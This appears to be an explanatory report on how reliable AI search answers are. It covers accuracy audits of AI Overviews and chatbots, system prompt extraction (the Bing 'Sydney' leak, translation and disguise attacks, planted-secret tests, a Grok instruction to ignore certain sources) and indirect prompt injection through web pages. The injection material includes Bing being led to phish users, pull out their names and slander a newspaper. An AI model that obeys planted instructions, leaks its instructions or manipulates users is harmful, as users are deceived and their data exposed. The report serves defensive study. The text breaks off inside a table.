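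An overview's accuracy, scored with the doctors' schemes, was unrelated to whether its links supported its statements. Overviews without links scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, against 39.2% for those with links. Gemini may have answered from its training and attached links afterwards, as in the post-rationalisation experiments. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this because they had no answers from the same model without search. Mistakes by the two AI judges would also make any real relationship between the scores look weaker. For users, the presence of links is not a sign that medical advice is right.

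### News answers rated by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) relied on human judges. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

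After the broadcasters removed the chatbots' names, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether each answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it hadn't expressed. The ratings for each criterion were no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

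| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All | 45% | 31% |

Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, although news reports often present the 45% as the share of answers that were wrong. Sourcing problems were more common; 42% of Gemini's answers, for example, gave no direct link. The overall rate for the other three chatbots was about 34%. Rates of significant accuracy problems were similar across all four, at between 18% and 22%.

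In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, often with a phrase such as "according to CBC News" and no link to CBC. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU acknowledges that this may have prompted some of these claims. Most people don't add such a request, so Gemini's sourcing problems may be less common in ordinary use.

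Old information caused many of the factual errors. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In another case, Perplexity found no report by a Georgian broadcaster that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

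The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results across the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The second round may have been easier because it had fewer questions about developing stories, as 22 organisations had to agree on the questions in advance. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

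The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models that newer ones have since replaced, so its percentages describe mid-2025. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome because they compete with chatbots for readers, and they used the results to call for action by AI companies and regulators.

### Errors made by AI judges

A common objection to the audits of AI Overviews is that one AI model cannot reliably check another. A judge that makes mistakes can still give a useful average, provided that people have measured its mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human judgements on 100 statements. People found 67 of them supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 (76.1%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 33 (9.1%). The true rate can then be estimated from the observed one:

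true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance rate) / (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

= (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) ≈ 0.567

After correction, the study estimates that 56.7% of cited statements are supported. The correction used only 100 statements, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even at the top of that range, almost a third of the cited statements would be unsupported.

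Oumi also checked its judges by hand and found that HallOumi had an error rate of about 3% on a sample of 25 accurate overviews. That is much better than the result on health, perhaps because HallOumi++ is newer or because trivia is easier to check. If HallOumi++ were as strict as its predecessor, the 67% figure would be too low. Oumi sells tools for building such models and advertises them in its account of the study.

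The judge in the study by Xu and colleagues agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts and was too lenient in the other two. But the software that first split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of their facts, so the 89% figure covers only the claims it found.

The rise in unsupported answers between the two rounds is better evidence than the 39% figure, because a judge that was too strict in October was probably too strict in February as well. However, a change in the style or length of the answers could still bias the judge's ratings.

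### The missing human comparison

None of these audits measured how often people would get the same questions wrong using an ordinary search engine. The EBU's journalists did not rate their own broadcasters' articles by the same criteria, and no doctors answered the HealthBench questions under a three-minute limit. Without such comparisons, an audit can show that a service makes mistakes but not whether people would be better off without it.

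Some studies partly compare AI answers with older search features. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports the NPR test of foreign propaganda, in which chatbots did better than ordinary search results and the AI summaries above those results did worse. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy to compare overviews with featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google displays prominently. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets included medical safeguards, so an overview that lacks a warning may be no worse than the older feature. When both appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases, which leaves users to work out which to believe.

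Audits can also compare a model with search to the same model without it. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company says that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. But when Ceron and colleagues tested three leading models with and without web search, search did not consistently improve the reliability, fairness and safety of their answers. Their questions were broader than trivia, and search probably helps most when the answer is a specific fact found on a web page.

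### Estimates of the total number of errors

The New York Times article estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour from the 9% error rate and Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year. The calculation, 5 trillion × 0.09 / 8,760 hours, gives about 51 million an hour and assumes that every search produces an overview.

*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a lower total of up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, which matches the same calculation if half of all searches produce an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the study of trending searches, the total would be about 62 billion a year, or 7 million an hour.

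These totals differ by a factor of seven, even before accounting for doubts about the error rate. All of them apply a rate measured on difficult trivia to searches for the weather, a shop's opening hours or a particular website. The number of wrong answers is surely large, since even a 1% error rate would produce billions a year at any of these volumes. A better estimate would need a random sample of real searches, which only Google has.

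## How hidden instructions leak

A language model can also reveal text that its operator meant to hide. Microsoft opened a limited preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within two days, two students separately got it to print its system prompt.

### The Sydney disclosure

Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and asked for the opening of the document above. The chatbot responded to this direct prompt injection with a list of rules for "Sydney", a code name Microsoft had used internally.

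Willison quotes several of the hidden instructions. Sydney was to call itself "Bing Search", not disclose the name Sydney, and refuse to write jokes or poems for influential politicians. If a user asked for the rules or tried to change them, it was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent". An Ars Technica report archived in the AI Incident Database adds rules about the style of answers and the copyright in books and song lyrics. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, the instructions also gave 2021 as the end of the model's own knowledge, which only web search could update.

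At first, nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the list was real. The Decoder warned that the chatbot might have made it up, although Liu noted that repeated attempts produced similar text. On 9 February, Marvin von Hagen, another university student, obtained the list by a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer. Other users also obtained it, some by claiming to have switched on a developer mode, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

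WinBuzzer (2023) reported that Microsoft appeared to have blocked the disclosure by that Friday, but that Liu suspected the change was small and could still be bypassed. The following week, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed in The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that the rules were genuine and described them as part of "an evolving list of controls".

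Von Hagen later asked Bing for its opinion of him. The chatbot searched the web, found his post about its rules and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The episode points to a practical problem for researchers, because once a leaked prompt is on the web, an AI search service can find a copy and recite that instead of the prompt in its context.

### Why a secrecy rule does not hold

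The system prompt has to be in the context, where the model can copy it. Bing's rule to keep the prompt secret was just another line in that prompt. When a user asks to see the prompt, the model has two conflicting instructions. Training it to favour the operator's instruction makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Many requests succeed because they do not look like requests for a secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that revised its requests based on the replies. A request that named the system prompt failed, but a request to check the model's "prompt instructions" revealed part of the prompt. The attacker got the whole prompt when it asked for help with a programming task that needed the prompt as input.

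A more strongly worded rule may not help much. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for four models, then compared them with what an automated attacker recovered. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 with a rule against disclosure. A long description of known attacks and how to respond to them lowered it to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple rule increased the similarity from 0.60 to 0.62.

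### Leaks in other words

Hidden instructions can leak without being repeated word for word. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts text as a leak if it is identical, nearly identical or equivalent in meaning to the original, whether it appears in one reply or over several. For example, a shopping assistant leaks an instruction if it tells a user, in any wording, that it must recommend its owner's products first.

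Translation is an easy way to extract hidden instructions. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) extracted Bing Chat's prompt in Japanese and translated it back into English. The same request in English failed, probably because Microsoft's software blocked answers that copied the prompt.

The researchers then tested a filter of this kind, which returned an empty answer if the output shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped every attempt to get a direct copy from GPT-4 and two other models. But when the researchers asked models to disguise the text in a reversible way, Llama-2-chat-70B still leaked 68% to 80% of the prompts, depending on the collection. Alpaca-7B, a small model, leaked almost none because it could not disguise the text as asked.

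In a more recent study, Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems with an output filter, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The filter blocked answers containing pieces of the system prompt, and the researchers counted a leak only if the answer contained the secrets, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. A translated or encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted, so the result doesn't show that the filter stops every leak. The filter is still worth having, since it blocks exact copies of a password however persuasive the attacker is. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

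Models can also give away a secret without anyone asking for it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) put a word in the system prompt, told models not to reveal or hint at it, and had them write stories. A guesser then had to pick the secret word from two options. It chose correctly for 78% of the stories by Claude Opus 4.6, against 50% by chance. GPT-5.4 hid the word better, with a rate of 42%, which is closer to chance. When Claude was told to avoid every association with the word, its rate fell to 25%, which is also a leak because a guesser who reversed each choice would be right 75% of the time.

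A model's refusal to reveal a secret when asked is weak evidence that the secret won't leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but the researchers' software still detected traces of it in the models' other output.

### Comparing the extracted text with the original

If researchers have the original prompt, they can measure how much of it an attacker recovered. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used two tests. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the extracted text. An approximate match allows small differences:

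length of the longest common subsequence / length of the prompt ≥ 90%

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the lawn service's system prompt is "Keep the answer short. Cite a page for each recommendation. Warn about toxic products." Counting each of its 14 words as one token and ignoring capitals gives these results:

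| Extracted text | Shared words in order | Approximate match? | Are the rules right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt without "the" | 13/14 = 93% | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate translation into Japanese | 0/14 = 0% | No | Yes |
| The prompt with "Do not" before "warn" | 14/14 = 100% | Yes | No, the last rule is reversed |

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found the same fault in standard scores. Their example was a prompt telling an assistant to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version telling it to refuse scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored 27. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, also wrongly ranked the refusal version higher, at 97 against 87 for the paraphrase.

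Other measures compare the meaning of whole passages. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. Two texts with similar embeddings score close to 1 even if they share few words, so the measure works well for paraphrases. However, a high score does not show that every rule is correct.

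Li and colleagues therefore added a score for the share of the prompt's key terms that the attacker recovers, but this score does not penalise additions. In one of their examples, the attacker got a perfect score by recovering every key term in a warehouse chatbot's prompt, including the rule for reordering stock when fewer than ten units remain. The recovered text also contained invented instructions to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance.

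### Judging a leak without the original

An outsider usually has no original to compare with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's solution was to make many attempts and check whether they agreed, on the assumption that a model would invent something different each time. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extracted texts to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the others:

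P(eᵢ) = average over π of f(eᵢ | π(other extractions))

- eᵢ is one extracted text.
- f is the trained model's estimate of the share of the prompt that eᵢ contains.
- π is a random order of the other extractions, and averaging over several orders keeps the order from affecting the result.

The attacker's final guess is the text with the highest P. The researchers tested this on prompts they already knew, using 11 models and up to 105 requests per prompt. The share of prompts with an approximate match ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for Llama-2-chat-70B, and was 86% for GPT-4. When P was above 90%, more than nine in ten guesses were right for all the models reported except Alpaca-7B, for which about eight in ten were right.

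Extracted copies of a prompt can agree with each other and still differ from the published version. The researchers extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and compared it with a version that Anthropic had made public. In every language, the extracted text lacked three of the published sentences and included one new one. The researchers thought Anthropic had most likely updated the prompt in the meantime, in which case both texts were genuine.

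*Just Ask* relies on agreement much more heavily. Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they tested, but they define success as an average of at least 0.7 across two consistency scores. One score measures agreement between repeated attempts with the same method, and the other measures agreement between attempts with different methods. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model with web search, scored 0.91 and 0.79, for an average of 0.85.

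Only one of the 41 extractions, from Grok, was a verbatim copy. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% were little more than the model's identity and general advice to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model could write such advice from training alone, and would probably write much the same each time. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Programmers who use it normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 may have had no hidden prompt to leak.

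The study has better evidence for some systems. The text it obtained from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI, Grok's developer, had published. In controlled tests, consistency also correlated closely with similarity to the true prompt. But every model in those tests had a real prompt to reveal, so the tests do not show how consistent an invented one would be.

### Which models leaked a planted secret in 2026

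Planting a secret in the system prompt lets researchers tell a real leak from an invented one. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) used a random code of 16 letters and digits. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ such codes, so a model that prints the right one has copied it. The prompt told the model never to reveal the code, even through translation or games. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to make the model reveal it.

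The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October. It failed with 50 models, and the other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. Despite the rule against translation, 116 models revealed the code after a single request for a French translation.

| Developer | Models that revealed the code | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
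| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Perplexity | Sonar, Sonar Pro, Sonar Pro Search, Sonar Deep Research | Sonar Reasoning Pro |

The table is a selection, but the newest models from the four largest American developers in it did well. The agent spent about 2,700 more conversations on the most resistant models and obtained only one more code. Repeated attempts had worked against earlier models. In April, Deep and colleagues' attacker got all three planted secrets from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10 rounds of ten requests each, and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 300 rounds.

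The 296 models do not all leak equally often, but Serpa and colleagues stopped counting after the first success and did not repeat attempts to measure a rate. They also looked only for the exact code, so a resistant model might still have paraphrased its other instructions. They tested models with a short, artificial prompt, whereas an AI search product adds retrieved pages, a longer prompt and sometimes a filter. The result therefore shows a weakness in four of Perplexity's models but does not show that its website would reveal a password.

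### What a leak exposes

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) classified the text of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. About 58% of the words explained how to use tools, and only 5% concerned safety policy. In the five prompts for search and research assistants, most of the text was about formatting and citations. The percentages are rough, because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a check.

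Leaking such a prompt does not expose the model itself or other users' conversations. Instructions planted in web pages can expose users' data, but that is a separate attack. The Sydney leak embarrassed Microsoft, but the prompt's rules on tone and copyright contained little worth stealing.

Companies have reasons to keep prompts confidential. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito point out that the prompt may be most of what distinguishes such a product. A competitor who copies the prompt avoids the work of developing it. An attacker can also learn from a prompt which requests the model will refuse and which exceptions it allows.

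There is some evidence for this second risk. Li and colleagues found that adding an extracted prompt to an injection attack on a chatbot raised the attack's success rate by at least 6.7 percentage points. But they also reworded the attack when they added the prompt, so the extracted text may not account for the whole gain.

A leaked system prompt can do serious damage when it contains a password or an access key. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists system prompt leakage among its ten main risks for language model applications. According to Serpa and colleagues, OWASP says operators should neither expect the system prompt to stay hidden nor rely on it as a security control. They should therefore keep passwords, keys and database details out of it.

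The part about security controls matters even if the prompt never leaks. Suppose the lawn service has trade prices for professional gardeners and tells the model to show them only to account holders. A user who gets the model to ignore that rule can see the prices without seeing the prompt. It would be safer for ordinary software to check the user's account before adding trade prices to the context. Many companies seem to rely on weaker protection. Patsakis and colleagues found some defence against injection in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, but for most of those 35 the only defence was an instruction not to disclose the prompt.

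### The Grok instruction about Musk and Trump

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers partly from web pages and posts on the social network X. In February 2025, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions, eWeek reported. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could hardly have found this bias by checking Grok's answers.

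The line came from the part of the prompt that accompanied search results, according to a post on X quoted by Latin Times. Output reproduced by etn.se shows it listed with more ordinary rules, such as not inventing information that the references did not support. Grok could follow all of these rules at once by discarding the sources that disagreed and writing an answer that the remaining ones fully supported. Citation recall and precision would not reveal the omission, because they compare an answer only with the pages it cites.

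Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had not invented the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Outsiders can't verify who made the change or count the answers it affected.

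Babuschkin argued that the case supported xAI's policy of leaving its prompts unprotected so that users could see its instructions to Grok. This is a good argument about detection, since a user found the line by asking for it. But xAI's review had not stopped one employee from changing how Grok treated its sources. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentioned the episode three months later, when Grok's political answers had changed again.

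### Published prompts

Some companies publish their system prompts, so users do not need to extract them. xAI has put Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Anthropic includes Claude's in its release notes, where the earliest is dated July 2024. Researchers can compare the published prompts with extracted versions, and users can see when a rule has changed.

A published prompt may be only part of what the model reads. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published ones averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked text contained 76% to 94% of the published wording, which suggests that much of the leaked text was genuine. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%. Nobody has verified the rest of the leaked text.

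Most of the extra text was about tools. This gap matters for AI search because instructions about tools can govern when a model searches and how it treats the results. The Grok instruction was of this kind. A company could publish its chatbot's general rules accurately and still omit such a line, so a useful disclosure would have to include the instructions that accompany search results.

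## Instructions planted in web pages

Strangers, as well as the operator, can put hidden instructions in a model's context. In indirect prompt injection, they do this through a web page, which the model may read when a user asks an ordinary question, such as one about a lawn.

### Five steps from the page to the user

A planted instruction harms a user only if five things happen in turn. The search system retrieves the page (R). The instruction survives text extraction and any shortening (E). The system places that text in the context (C). The model obeys the instruction (O). Finally, the result affects the user (U), for example because they buy the wrong product. The overall chance is:

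P(harm) = P(R) × P(E | R) × P(C | R, E) × P(O | R, E, C) × P(U | R, E, C, O)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor counts only the cases that got through all the earlier steps. For the herbicide seller's hidden line, with invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Case | Retrieved | Survives extraction | Enters the context | Obeyed | Affects the user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
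| Starting point | 20% | 70% | 80% | 5% | 50% | 0.28% |
| The search always retrieves the page | 100% | 70% | 80% | 5% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Extraction removes most hidden text | 20% | 7% | 80% | 5% | 50% | 0.028% |
| The model obeys one time in 200 | 20% | 70% | 80% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.028% |

Making any one step ten times less likely makes the whole attack ten times less likely, and making any step impossible stops it. But even a 0.28% chance of success would mean 2,800 victims among a million users asking about herbicides.

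Most experiments measure only one or two of the steps, and a high score on one can be weak evidence about the rest. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval and obedience separately in *SearchInject*. They selected 104 cases in which a planted page ranked among the top five results, then gave those results to two small models. Neither model clearly carried out a planted instruction in any case, although four cases in each run were too ambiguous to judge.

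### The Bing demonstrations of 2023

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that strangers could attack a model by planting instructions in the pages it retrieves. Earlier research on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

Researchers tested instructions planted in web pages on Bing Chat, which ran in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and could read whatever page the user had open. They hid the instructions in the code of pages stored on their own computers, so that the public would not come across them. The instructions often worked on the first attempt, and Bing usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's software ended the chat when a user typed a known kind of attack, but not when similar text came from a page.

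In some demonstrations, the planted instructions slanted Bing's answers. Bing gave false summaries of search results, and in one test it denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In other tests it produced advertisements without labeling them as such.

Another instruction told Bing to exclude The New York Times as a source. When the researchers asked about the newspaper, Bing replied that it was known for misinformation. Asked for evidence, Bing ran new searches and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which had nothing to do with accuracy. The planted text had therefore influenced the later searches as well as the first answer.

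Bing also passed on harmful links. It told the user they had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it, and it added pressure by saying the offer would soon expire. The planted text contained no instructions on how to persuade the user. In a less noticeable version of the attack, the link appeared among the suggestions for further reading, where users expect links.

In the most elaborate demonstration, Bing extracted personal information from a researcher playing the user. The researcher asked about the next day's weather. Bing answered, asked about the user's plans and job, and found out that the user was a journalist. It then asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" online community whose web address contained a scrambled copy of the name. Clicking such a link sends the address, and so the name, to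 whoever runs the site.

An attack can also look like an ordinary hallucination. In one test, the planted text made Bing replace the letters in its search queries with similar-looking characters. The searches then returned irrelevant pages, and Bing sometimes invented an answer and cited one of those pages. A user who checked the link would find that the page didn't support the answer, but would have no reason to suspect a third party.

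Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often these attacks worked. They also began with the page already open, so they skipped retrieval, which is often the hardest step for an attacker. Their evidence shows what a model of that period could do after reading a planted instruction, but not how often users of live search would encounter one.

### Tests on live search services

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization* (2024) extended the experiments to the commercial services Bing and Perplexity. It showed that text on a third party's page could make the service promote that party's product or discredit a rival's. Some pages contained explicit instructions, and others relied only on misleading claims.

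In December 2024, The Guardian tested OpenAI's new ChatGPT search on websites it had built with text hidden from human visitors. According to The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users*, the hidden text could make ChatGPT assess a product positively even when the same page carried negative reviews. A large amount of hidden praise could sway the answer even without an instruction. A security researcher also found that ChatGPT could pass on malicious code from a website.

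The Guardian believed this to be the first demonstration of such a weakness on a live AI search product, but the tests on Bing and Perplexity had appeared six months earlier. The Guardian's test examined what ChatGPT did after reading a page, not whether a search would have found that page among competing ones. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it used a "variety of methods" against malicious sites and was continuing to improve, but it did not address the finding directly.

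The security company Tenable (2025) found that a website could recognise ChatGPT's search crawler and give it a page with planted instructions, while giving other visitors a harmless one. The harmless version could keep its place in Bing's index, and someone who opened the cited page to check a suspicious answer would see nothing wrong. Tenable listed no fix when it published the finding.

### Getting a planted page retrieved

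A search system is unlikely to retrieve an instruction that has nothing to do with the user's question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this with 100 queries from each of 11 standard document collections, the largest of which held 8.8 million items. They planted one text per query, and when that text was only an instruction, the system never returned it among the top five results.

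The researchers then put a short string of words in front of the instruction. Software chose the words to bring the text's embedding close to the query's. In seven collections, a string of five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, with success rates typically above 80%. Preparing an attack on one query cost as little as $0.21 with a commercial embedding model.

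The planted text enters the top five when:

similarity(query, planted text) > similarity(query, fifth-best genuine document)

The size of the collection therefore matters less than how closely its fifth-best match resembles the query. In the 8.8-million-item collection, that document's similarity to the query averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. An attacker has the best chance in a data void, where few documents closely match the query.

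Chang and colleagues tested their 21-cent attack only on systems that rank by embeddings, so their results do not show that it would put a page at the top of Google. They did not try live web search, systems that combine embeddings with keyword matching, or systems that re-rank the results before passing them to the model. The attacker also has to know or guess the embedding model. A string prepared with one small open model put the text in the top five for only 10% of queries on an OpenAI model, although strings prepared with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

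Older tricks can also work if the page is about the right subject. Zhou and colleagues built planted pages around queries to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and ranked them with a standard keyword method. Pages that repeated the query's main words in the title and opening sentence reached the top ten every time. Pages that copied a relevant abstract and added an instruction at the end reached it 76% of the time. The collection was tiny compared with the web, where many more pages would compete. But a herbicide seller may not need a trick, because its product page is about herbicides and may already rank well.

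### Why readers cannot see what the model reads

A web page's code contains text and rules for displaying it. A browser applies the rules before showing the page, but extraction software usually discards them and keeps only the text. When that happens, a line that a seller has used the rules to hide reaches the model with no sign that human visitors never saw it.

Other parts of a page never appear on screen. Programmers leave comments in the code, site owners add descriptions for search engines, and the server sends technical notes, called headers, before the page itself. Whether an instruction in one of these places reaches the model depends on how the service processes pages. Software that keeps only the page's text would leave out the headers, so an instruction placed where people can't see it may not reach the model either.

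Shortening a page also makes it uncertain whether a planted instruction reaches the model. A service that keeps only the first few hundred words will drop an instruction at the bottom of a long page, while one that selects passages relevant to the query may keep only the passage containing the instruction.

### A survey of 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for instructions already planted in web pages. Their sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They used software to search it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles about the subject.

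The researchers confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. Most were near-copies of one another. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

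The next table groups the instances by aim. Some have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the AI system's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
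| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions seem to target software that copies websites in bulk, not AI search. The main exception is promotion, which made up about a tenth of the instances, and much of that tenth came from a few sites. One host supplied 541 copies of a text that instructed AI systems to treat its page as the authoritative source on a subject and to distrust all others.

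About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page or the server's response that browsers do not display. Headers alone held 7,887, just over half of all instances. Another 4,608 were in the ordinary body of a page. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, only 236 of these instructions were visible, 2,703 were hidden by the site's design, and most of the others had disappeared since October. The most common ways to hide text were to give it nearly the same colour as its background, put it behind another element or place it outside the visible area. Many pages combined several of these methods.

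Site operators had written 80.6% of the instances in the crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user contributions such as comments. The last group was small, but it shows that a trustworthy site can carry an instruction that its owner did not write.

The practice began before 2025. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an instruction.

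### What Google found in the same archive

Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place in its document, and had people check the results.

Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts at promotion, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI systems away. One was an invisible line instructing AI assistants to change their tone. A more hostile one was meant to send them to a page that never stopped loading, presumably to waste their time. One long promotional instruction appeared to come from an automated marketing tool, which would make the method easy to repeat on many sites.

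Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. They looked like experiments by individual site owners and did not use the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The rise suggests growing interest, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

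Both studies found that most planted instructions are crude and that few are meant for theft. However, they used the same archive and similar lists of phrases, so they can miss the same instructions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### What eight pages in a million means

The rate in the crawl is low:

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

If an AI search service read ten randomly chosen pages for each answer, about one answer in 12,400 would involve a page with a planted instruction. Most of those instructions would be pranks or attempts to deter bots. Someone who asks about a well-covered subject on a typical day probably faces a low risk.

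The rate of eight per million measures how common planted instructions are among web pages, but a user's risk depends on which pages appear for a particular query and how many people ask it. Neither search services nor attackers choose pages at random. The herbicide seller needs only one page that ranks well for "best crabgrass killer". That page would barely change the overall rate, yet everyone who asked the question could receive an answer based on it.

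The crawl also misses places where planted instructions may be common. Common Crawl leaves out most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X because it skips pages that require a login or block crawlers. Google says people have seen prompt injections on social media, but has left those for a separate study. The crawl would also miss a page that shows its instructions only to one company's crawler, as in Tenable's demonstration. Searching for a list of phrases cannot find instructions inside images, and it may miss unusual wording or languages other than English. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

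### How often models obey

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues randomly chose 100 different instructions and a page containing each one. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. A person then checked each response.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
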